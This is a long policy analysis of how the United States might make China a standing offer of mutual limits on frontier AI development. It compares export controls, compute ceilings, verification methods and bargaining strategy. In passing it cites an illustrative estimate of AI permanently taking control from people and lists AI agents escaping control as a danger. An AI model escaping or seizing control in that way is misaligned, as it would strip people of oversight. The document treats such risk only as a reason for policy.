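Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are at the far end of the range with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They acknowledge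 that this gives up the American lead, so it isn't a hedge. But they wrote the full text of an agreement, so a government could at least see what it would be signing.

| Plan | What happens to the lead | What China could join | What starts the restraint | If China refuses or cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Keep it as large as possible | Limits ranging from a bioweapons ban to a pause | Not stated | Democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows |
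| Institute for Progress | Extend it, perhaps to over two years | Joint risk guidelines and talks on verification | A risk threshold that the government has yet to set | The United States still has a longer lead and better defences |
| AI Futures Project | Spend some of it on safety | An international version of American rules | The United States starts alone, at the latest when AI can fully automate coding | The United States speeds up again |
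| Scher and colleagues | Give it up | A halt that binds both countries | The agreement taking effect | Sanctions, then steps to disrupt the offending project |

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September talks between the two governments, the Center for American Progress wanted them to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore what else they might agree on. This is a sensible agenda for a first meeting, which could lead to an offer.

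### Which parts of the lead to keep

A lead in AI has several parts, and a deal could limit one without affecting the others. The United States has more capable models, more chips for building the next ones, and secrets that China would like to copy. The United States could agree to stop improving its models for a time and still keep its chips and secrets.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and that its models are about eight months ahead. It thinks tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times and, together with an end to distillation, might extend the models' lead to over two years.

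Washington is some way from that, partly because legal sales, smuggling and rentals already narrow the lead. The institute adds that weak enforcement may be letting foundries make chips for Chinese front companies. The White House says Moonshot used cloud services in Thailand to train Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's best chips.

A compute advantage is useful insurance in a deal, because if China broke a freeze, the side with ten times the chips could restart faster. But China would see the same chips as America's means of breaking out first. The AI Futures Project shares this worry, because chips that pile up during an agreement could power a very fast burst of progress if the agreement collapsed. Its *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a remedy.

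Protecting secrets is easier to combine with an offer, since it doesn't threaten China and the coalition would want to do it anyway. The institute cites RAND's estimate that a trial secure data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a full-scale one $277 million to $345 million. The AI Futures Project suggests that America might end up further ahead by slowing down while it improves security, because otherwise China could steal the most dangerous models soon after American companies finish them.

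The group also thinks slowing down would shrink the lead less than one might expect. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because it would have no new American models to distil and no new methods to copy. Those figures imply that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of its present pace. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and think an American pause would provide around six months. By either estimate, the United States could pause alone for a year at most before China caught up.

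### What is on offer, and what sets it off

The most detailed limits come from the AI Futures Project's domestic rules, which it thinks could also work internationally. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies wouldn't be tempted to disguise other research as safety research, because they would have to publish it and competitors would get the results for free.

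Another rule would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. In the version the group likes best, outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the government would set a monthly limit. The limit could be tighter if China regulated similarly and looser if China accelerated. This resembles a standing offer in that Beijing could see in advance how Washington would respond to either choice.

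The group's illustrative numbers show why it wants more than domestic rules. It supposes that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control from people, and that American rules alone could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about the inputs, but if the numbers are even roughly plausible, the remaining risk is still a very strong reason to want an agreement.

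Chips could also be part of the offer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules for advanced AI, and that only certified countries may import advanced chips. China could then earn access through safety regulation, without changing its system of government. Amodei and the Institute for Progress would keep the best chips out of China, which makes their approach less vulnerable to cheating but also less attractive to Beijing.

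The institute would have the restraint start if automated AI research became dangerous enough. Companies would then move people and compute to safety work or to putting existing AI to use. The institute wants CAISI, the government's testing centre, to develop the thresholds that would trigger this shift.

The wording of a pause threshold decides who gains from it. If each country must stop when its own developers reach the threshold, the United States stops first and China catches up. If both must stop as soon as either one reaches it, China stays behind for as long as the deal lasts. Beijing would want the first rule and Washington the second. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would need developers in several countries to stop "under the same conditions". Either rule could fit that description.

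The nine-month rule avoids part of this quarrel because it slows both countries without holding either at a fixed level. But inspectors would have to know which models Chinese researchers use every day, which is much more intrusive than tracking how many chips a country has.

### What each side could check

Anthropic conceded in the same document that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Most of the checks researchers have proposed work only at sites that inspectors already know about.

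| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from sales and factory records | Roughly how much compute a country has | Smuggled chips and undeclared domestic production |
| Looking for large data centres with satellites, heat sensors and spies | Where the big sites are | Small or disguised sites, and usually what the chips are doing |
| Metering power and other signals inside a data centre | What type of work is probably running | The purpose of the work, and work that imitates another type |
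| Security features inside chips | Limited facts about how the owner uses them | Chips without the features, and owners who tamper with them |
| Re-running samples of past work | Whether the operator described the work honestly | Work that the operator left out of the records |
| AI inspectors that read secret files and then erase their memory | A narrow answer, such as whether a breach occurred | Files the operator withholds, and flaws in the inspecting model |
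| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | How a developer trains and tests its models | Projects in other places |

#### Counting chips

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would set a low ceiling, since they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

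An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve half of that in practice. At that rate, a hidden site with sixteen H100s would take roughly four years to reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations. It would need far more chips to finish in three months, so the exemption for small owners seems safe at first.

| Ceiling on training | H100s needed to exceed it in three months | Approximate cost of the chips |
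|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 250 | $8 million |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,500 | $80 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | 25,000 | $800 million |

A low ceiling is therefore much harder to enforce against hidden sites. An inspector is unlikely to find 250 missing chips in a country with a large AI industry, but 25,000 in one place would need a large building and a lot of electricity. Smuggling could still supply sites at even the highest ceiling in the table. At the same price per chip, the $2.5 billion worth of servers that American prosecutors say smugglers diverted to China would be enough for about three such sites.

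Better methods also make monitoring harder each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A model that needs 250 chips today would need about 84 next year, 28 the year after and nine in the third year, which is below their limit for unmonitored owners. The Institute for Progress thinks the rate may now be at least tenfold a year, which would bring the model below that limit within two years.

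This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training, which is probably the least popular part of their plan. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Intelligence agencies could watch for banned work, and inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. At monitored sites, inspectors would allow only approved training methods, so an unfamiliar one would suggest someone had done forbidden research. But a government that wanted to cheat could intimidate its scientists or move a few hundred of them to a secret laboratory.

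Without such a ban, the coalition would have to keep lowering the ceiling, so a standing offer based on compute can't stay the same for long.

Some of the controls that protect the lead would also help count chips. The institute wants American chipmakers to keep track of their customers and the Commerce Department to build a registry from their records. It also supports the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to verify their location. Both measures would make smuggling harder and provide a better initial inventory for a future agreement. China is unlikely to join a registry that Washington designed to enforce export controls, so the coalition would probably have to accept a shared one in any deal. The shared registry would also have to cover countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, where Chinese developers use chips that inspections in China would miss.

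#### Inside a known data centre

Checking a declared site is more promising. A meter can record how much power the chips draw, and its readings can be used to infer what kind of work they are doing without any sensitive information leaving the building. This might reveal a large training run at a site that is supposed to serve customers.

The distinction between serving customers and training is blurred because serving customers can also produce training data. The AI Futures Project describes how a company might have an outside firm use the company's models to generate data and send it back. The meter would show a model answering requests, as expected. The group would forbid companies to buy such data or train on customer records, and would use auditors to enforce this.

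Inspectors can catch other kinds of cheating by re-running past work. The operator keeps a record of every job, and inspectors choose some at random and repeat them, using equipment that hides the contents from them. If a fraction *f* of the recorded jobs is fraudulent and inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one fraudulent job is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the jobs are fraudulent, 300 tests give a 95% chance. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 tests to reach 95%. This is encouraging because a forbidden training run large enough to matter would probably take up much more than 0.1% of a data centre's work.

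The calculation assumes that the records are complete, but an operator could leave out a job. Inspectors would therefore compare the records with the power readings, and someone would have to check the meter for tampering. For this reason, the methods work best together.

These checks can also all fail together. Suppose that meters, chip features, repeated jobs and embedded evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation at a declared site. Together they would expose it 76% of the time. But a competent cheat would use an undeclared site, where none of the four could expose the violation and detection would depend on satellites, spies and informers.

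#### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedding evaluators in AI companies is the method closest to ordinary practice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, already has employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He wants evaluators to examine companies' training processes as well as their finished models, and considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

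Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's post noted that bank examiners have a legal right to enter, whereas an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict them once their findings become damaging. Governments could fix this with a law. A harder problem is that Beijing would learn little from American evaluators unless it trusted them, and China would have to admit equivalent evaluators to its own companies. The AI Futures Project expects choosing auditors to be much harder for the two countries together than for Washington alone.

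#### How ready is the technology?

None of the more technical methods is mature. The Institute for Progress reports that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on technical verification for AI, and that most of the promising ideas haven't reached a working prototype. Nvidia sells chips with some security features, but those features would need to be much more robust before rival governments could rely on them, because a country with physical possession of a chip can attack it in ways an ordinary customer can't.

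The shortage of equipment is cheap to fix by the industry's standards. A single advanced server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and a good test cluster tens of millions. Even $50 million would be less than 0.02% of American private investment in AI in 2025. The institute wants CAISI and the companies to run a joint programme that builds test clusters and eventually a complete data centre open to verification. It also proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about their computers and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching cheats. This would test verification systems much better than asking their designers whether they work.

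If a crisis came before any of this was ready, governments would have to use tools they already trust. They could put human inspectors in the few largest data centres, use satellites and spies to look for others, and sign a rough deal for perhaps three months while engineers worked on something better. Such a deal might be worth having, but the AI Futures Project warns that without preparation each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because the other could not tell harmless uses from dangerous ones. Weak verification therefore makes the offer worse, because governments are far less likely to accept such a shutdown than a narrow limit on training.

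### Refusal, cheating and expiry

If China refused the offer, a coalition with a hedged strategy could keep building, or slow down for a while in the hope that Beijing would change its mind. The AI Futures Project proposes that America speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. That requires somebody to notice in time, and a government that waited for unmistakable evidence could lose most of its remaining lead before it acted.

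Responding to cheating is harder because the evidence will usually be ambiguous. Suppose that one data centre in 100 is cheating, and that a meter raises the alarm at 80% of the cheating sites and 5% of the honest ones. Only about 14% of the alarms would come from cheating sites. If a coalition abandoned the deal at the first alarm, it would usually be punishing an honest partner, but ignoring alarms would encourage cheating. A sensible agreement would give each side the right to demand a prompt inspection after an alarm, and would treat a refusal as much stronger evidence of cheating than the alarm.

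Scher and colleagues propose a sequence that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with action to disrupt a project. They would begin with an executive council of the United States and China and let each country gather its own evidence. That arrangement is realistic, since neither country would let the other decide whether it had cheated, but it leaves no neutral judge to settle a dispute between them. A hedge has one advantage over their plan, because a coalition that has kept its chip controls can protect itself by resuming work, without bombing or sabotaging anything.

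The plans give the least detail on when an offer should expire. Scher and colleagues describe when a halt might end, for instance after researchers had spent years successfully solving AI alignment problems, but that concerns an agreement already in force. The AI Futures Project puts the natural limit of American self-restraint at about a year if China keeps going. Washington could then return to full speed but keep the offer open by telling Beijing that it would stop again on the same terms.

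It makes more sense to tie the offer's expiry to verification than to a fixed date. A fixed date would put pressure on China, but it would have nothing to do with whether a deal is still useful. An offer to cap training should lapse, or change, once developers can exceed the cap with too few chips to detect. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, a cap on training isn't enough, and inspectors also have to control how people use existing models. The coalition could publish these conditions with the offer, so that Chinese leaders would know that waiting would eventually bring more intrusive terms.

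### Does American policy amount to a hedge?

By late November 2026 the United States had chip controls to protect its lead and a dialogue with China, but it had made no standing offer. It had not published any limit that it would accept if China did. The closest it had come to preparing an offer was the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected from the dialogue. The institute had suggested that the September talks also cover joint guidelines for automated AI research and the choice of verification methods, including whether each country should audit the other or let a third party do it. Neither subject appears in the published results. Joint guidelines have a small precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

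The president could probably sign an agreement, but he might not be able to carry it out. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down with very little preparation. One reader of its post objected that no federal law mentions limits on training, that courts have become suspicious of novel uses of emergency powers, and that a new law could take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Both may be right about different circumstances. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June shows that officials can act abruptly when they see a threat to national security, but Chinese negotiators would have reason to want a firmer legal basis for a promise lasting years.

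Verification was even further behind. The institute wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work on AI. The Pentagon agency DARPA would run a separate programme on verification, as its predecessor did in the 1960s when it developed satellites to detect secret nuclear tests. Those satellites helped the United States monitor the 1963 test ban, but no equivalent system exists for AI.

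An option to make a deal is of little use if nobody has built the means of checking one, and President Trump's statements against slowing down give Beijing no reason to expect a private offer. Some secrecy is normal in negotiations, but both problems remain even if the administration is, as a defender could say, keeping its options open and withholding its terms for now because they might reveal how much it would concede.

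Washington could start with a narrow offer to require permanent outside evaluators at its largest AI companies if China did the same. The two countries' evaluators would exchange findings on a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and AI agents that escape control. Congress would have to give the evaluators a legal right of access, and the two governments would have to agree on who the evaluators were. The arrangement wouldn't require new chips or a complete count of old ones, and the United States would keep every export control. The arrangement would do almost nothing to stop a secret project, but China would have a proposal it could accept, refuse or try to change. Washington has so far made no offer of that kind.

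## Does a standing offer do better than a later one?

If China is willing to limit its AI development, a standing offer lets Beijing accept mutual restraint before American pressure hardens its policy. The two countries avoid part of the race, and Chinese officials who favour limits have a proposal to defend. If China is determined to race, it can refuse openly, or drag out the talks, sign a deal and cheat on it.

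An open refusal would do the coalition little harm. Washington would learn something about Beijing's intentions and could more easily keep allies behind the chip controls, which hurt the allies' own companies. In July 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said allies would wonder why they should tighten their own exports when the United States was "prepared to trade them away", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). An allied government could defend its export limits more easily if Beijing had publicly turned down a fair offer.

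Stalling and cheating are more dangerous because they can make the coalition lose time. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how beneficial an early deal would be and how likely China is to want one.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the coalition scores each outcome from 0 to 100. The figures are purely illustrative.

| | China is willing | China is determined |
|---|---|---|
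| Later offer | 50 | 60 |
| Standing offer | 85 | 55 |

With a willing China, the later offer scores only 50 because the coalition runs a race it could have avoided, and Beijing may no longer want a deal by the time it ends. The standing offer scores 85 rather than 100 because its limits also bind the coalition and no inspection is perfect. With a determined China, the standing offer does slightly worse, since some cheating might go unnoticed for a while.

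If *p* is the probability that China is willing, the standing offer is worth 85*p* + 55(1 − *p*) and the later offer is worth 50*p* + 60(1 − *p*). The standing offer is better when 35*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above 12.5%. The public evidence is compatible with a *p* of about 25% to 60%, so on these numbers the coalition should make the standing offer even if it thinks China is probably determined to race.

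A supporter of the entente strategy could reply that 5 is far too small a loss. If holding the offer open against a determined China meant a loss of 30, the threshold would rise to 30/(30 + 35), or about 46%. Someone who thinks China is 25% likely to be willing should then wait, while someone who thinks it is 60% likely should still make the offer.

The gain of 35 from an early deal over a late one is just as open to dispute. Someone who fears uncontrolled AI as much as Tegmark does might put it higher. Someone confident that the coalition can control its AI, and that a longer lead will win stricter inspections, might put it at only 10.

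| Cost of the offer if China is determined | Threshold if an early deal gains 35 | Threshold if it gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 15 | 30% | 60% |
| 30 | 46% | 75% |

Making a standing offer uses up little of the coalition's lead by itself. The loss depends mostly on whether the coalition slows down before China signs. Suppose it is eight months ahead, works at full speed during the talks and halves its pace only after an agreement. If inspectors then take four months to discover that China is cheating, the coalition loses two months of its lead. If it had also worked at half speed through a year of talks, as a gesture of good faith, it would have lost another six months and its lead would be gone.

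The loss might be smaller if much of Chinese companies' progress depends on American models. *America First*, a blog post, suggests that slowing the release of new American capabilities might slow China too, without a treaty. The author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. The author also imagines American companies making faster progress in private than in public. That would protect the lead but add little time for safety work, and Beijing would have no reason to see it as restraint.

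If a Chinese refusal strengthened the alliance by more than the talks weakened it, the standing offer would be better whatever China intended. The coalition can also withdraw an offer that isn't working, which makes it less risky than a permanent choice between the two rows of the table.

### Do building and offering contradict each other?

Beijing might not believe an offer of restraint from a government that is tightening its chip controls. The trade truce reached in Geneva in 2025 gives this objection some support. CSIS's *London Calling* describes Beijing's frustration that Washington kept tightening export controls after the truce, partly by issuing guidance against using Huawei's chips anywhere in the world. China kept its own controls on rare earths, and Washington responded with new ones on jet engines, ethane and chip-design software. On 5 June Trump and Xi discussed by phone whether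 the truce would collapse.

A similar clash in November 2026 went better. On November 16, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. China's commerce ministry said the limits departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Eight days later, the ministry extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while holding on to "a re-escalation switch".

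Both episodes concern trade rather than limits on AI, but they suggest that Beijing can tolerate pressure during talks. It seems to react worst when new pressure looks like a breach of a recent agreement. The coalition could reduce that risk by listing in its offer the controls it will keep and the ones it may add, much as NATO announced its missile deployment in advance in 1979.

Washington's signals in November were confusing mainly because its agencies disagreed. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule for the Commerce Department to issue, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, had been pressing his staff to approve chip sales to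 China faster. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring back its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of those sales. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Chinese officials can't easily tell a government with a hedged strategy from a divided one. Published terms would help, but only if every agency followed them.

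Hostile language could also make a later deal harder to reach. Lorenzo Falcucci argued in his letter to The Straits Times that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but he thinks that putting them first gives up political room to manoeuvre. He also mentions a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though he notes that the study did not cover political leaders. Public reluctance could still matter a good deal in the United States, where 34 senators can block a treaty.

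But harsh words don't always prevent a deal. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty with it four years later. Friendly words don't guarantee a deal either. Asked about China policy on the day of the new chip rule, Trump said you don't "want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting that followed the friendliest of the year but said it wouldn't change America's basic choice to compete, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

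Insults probably damage an offer less than hostile aims do. A coalition can offer limits on AI to a government it calls authoritarian, but it can't credibly promise to leave that government alone while saying, however politely, that it hopes to bring it down.

### Can a security measure also be a bargaining chip?

Supporters of export controls usually justify them as protection against a lasting danger. If Washington trades the controls away, Beijing and US allies may conclude that security was never the real reason for them.

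The H20 shows how quickly this can happen. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China "for the indefinite future", because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In June Scott Bessent denied to Congress that there had been a "quid pro quo" with Beijing. In mid-July, when the administration decided to allow the sales, he called the control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Two weeks later he said of export controls that "there's nothing that's being exchanged for anything", according to International Trade Today (2025).

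In the bargaining, Beijing agreed to ease its restrictions on certain rare earths. But Washington got no limit on Chinese AI in return for the chips, and it gave other governments reason to doubt its explanations.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* distinguishes "foundational" controls, which are meant to contain China's chip and AI industries, from "transactional" ones, which Washington uses to bargain. It classes the limits on chipmaking equipment as foundational. The 2025 controls on chip-design software were transactional, and Washington soon withdrew them. The H20 control caused trouble because officials first presented it as foundational and then said it had been transactional all along.

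A coalition with a hedged strategy could avoid this by sorting its controls before any talks begin. Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former American ambassador to Russia, proposes a similar division for the whole relationship with China. He would withhold the most advanced AI chips as a core security interest but continue trade and some contact between AI researchers where these serve American interests.

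Some controls could also be conditional without losing their purpose, as long as the condition addresses the danger they are meant to prevent. If Washington withholds a chip because China might secretly use it to train a dangerous model, inspections that rule this out remove part of the reason for the control, while a shipment of rare earths does not. This reasoning doesn't cover controls meant to preserve the lead, because inspections would not stop China from catching up openly. The coalition should keep those controls out of the bargain or admit that it is trading away part of its lead.

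The US let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China on conditions that didn't address the danger from Chinese AI or require China to limit its AI in any way. In December 2025, Trump agreed to the sales in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A rule issued in January protected supplies for American customers, capped exports to China at half of what Nvidia sold in the US, and required independent testing and checks on buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

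By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional report summarised in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. But *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had arrived. When deliveries picked up in August, the companies had to keep most of their allowance of up to 100,000 chips each outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from that generation in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without publicly explaining why.

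Washington had therefore given away a possible reward for restraint without getting any restraint. It hadn't made China dependent on American chips either. Rhodium had warned in 2025 that if Washington lets China buy better chips whenever Chinese ones improve, Beijing has another reason to improve them.

Trump may be about to repeat the mistake. He told Fox News in November 2026 that the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. If Beijing expects to get them simply by waiting, the coalition can't later offer them in exchange for an agreement.

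### Would China use the talks to stall?

A determined China could keep talking for years without meaning to sign anything. This gains China very little as long as the coalition keeps building at full speed. The main danger is that Washington postpones new controls to keep the talks friendly. Before the Shenzhen summit, American media reported that Trump was putting off tougher chip limits.

China could benefit from such a delay just by remaining polite, and the effect on the American lead can be roughly estimated. The Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas data centres by the end of 2027. Closing that channel completely would raise the American compute advantage by about half. If each doubling of the advantage adds about 3.25 months to the lead, as the institute's figures imply, closing the channel would add a little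 under two months, about a quarter of an eight-month lead.

China's handling of its mineral exports suggests a remedy. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Beijing extended the suspension of its ban for only two months, to 27 January 2027, which roughly matches the end of the trade truce. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that Beijing did not abolish the underlying controls. It is in effect hedging by continuing to cooperate while keeping the means to stop at short notice. The coalition could likewise delay a planned control for 60 days at a time and let the delay end automatically if the talks produce nothing.

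### Would an early offer look weak?

China might read a standing offer as weakness, particularly if the coalition made it under pressure. Rhodium thinks Washington's H20 decision was an implicit acknowledgment that China's pressure over raw materials works. A Chinese official would reasonably conclude that more pressure brings more concessions. Some Chinese commentators have already treated Washington's interest in AI talks as a sign of fear, so the coalition should expect the same response to a more serious proposal.

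An offer looks less like surrender if the coalition makes it while ahead, continues to build, and asks China to accept the same limits. It would also help to state in advance what the coalition will do if China refuses. China could still respond by demanding more, but bargaining over terms is normal and wouldn't by itself reduce the coalition's lead.

American politicians may be harder to convince. Democrats in Congress attacked the decision to sell H20s, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China demanded an explanation. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats to push for stricter chip controls after the 2026 midterm elections. A mutual limit would be easier for a president to defend than a chip sale, because China would also give something up. But the president would still have to explain why American companies should accept limits while they were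 ahead.

### Would leaders keep building and forget the offer?

A hedged strategy seems most likely to fail this way. Companies, agencies and the armed forces have their own reasons to keep building, while very few people in Washington have careers that depend on an agreement with China.

In the third week of November 2026, US restrictions on China's access to chips were spelled out in more detail than the two countries' agreement on military AI. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the remote-access rule covers any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, the equivalent of several hundred advanced chips. Exporters need licences for most shipments to five countries, and data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get licences. Trump and Xi's agreement to keep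 humans in charge of military AI has no published text.

Congress could require that each new chip control come with a public statement of the terms on which the United States would relax it or accept a matching limit, and make one official responsible for pursuing those terms. This wouldn't force a president to negotiate in good faith, but it would make it easier to see if he neglected the offer. It would also give Beijing an offer more durable than Trump's friendship with Xi. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would have no trouble while both men were in power, but Trump had only about two years left in office.

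### When the hedge collapses into the entente strategy

A standing offer is useless if no Chinese government could accept it. If the coalition demanded that the Party give up censorship, that China stay permanently in second place, or that inspectors visit only Chinese data centres, it would be following the entente strategy while claiming to have tried something else.

In the illustrative example, if a willing China had only a 10% chance of accepting the terms, the expected gain from the offer would fall from 35 to 3.5, and the threshold would rise from 12.5% to 5/(5 + 3.5), or about 59%.

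Washington would also learn almost nothing from the refusal. If a determined China always refuses, the probability that China is willing would fall only from 50% to 47%. But many Americans would treat the refusal as proof that Beijing had chosen to race. An offer that no rival could accept may therefore be worse than no offer, because it makes mistaken distrust seem supported by evidence.

An offer with demanding terms can still be serious. Many people in 1981 thought Reagan had designed his proposal on missiles in Europe to be rejected, but Moscow later signed a very similar agreement. A fair test is whether Washington would consider the same terms if it were behind. Another is how the coalition responds to a counteroffer. If Beijing suggested neutral inspectors and Washington refused to discuss them, the original offer was probably never serious.

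### When the hedge collapses into unilateral restraint

The hedge can also fail if the coalition slows down to encourage talks that never end. If it advanced at half China's pace, it would lose an eight-month lead in 16 months, about half the time it took to negotiate the ABM Treaty.

This outcome could happen without anyone choosing it. Officials might slow one project as a gesture, delay a new control before a summit, and overlook a suspicious data centre to avoid embarrassing their Chinese colleagues. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, and there would always be another meeting a few weeks away to justify the next one.

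The coalition can protect itself by deciding beforehand how much of its lead it is willing to give up. If it is willing to lose two months of its eight-month lead, it can work at half speed for four months. It would then return to full speed unless China had signed and inspectors had started work, but it would keep the offer open on the same terms.

The slowdown should end automatically unless both sides agree to extend it, so that China would need to give the coalition a reason to agree. If officials instead had to decide when to return to full speed, they would seem to be ending the talks, and Beijing could count on their reluctance to do so.
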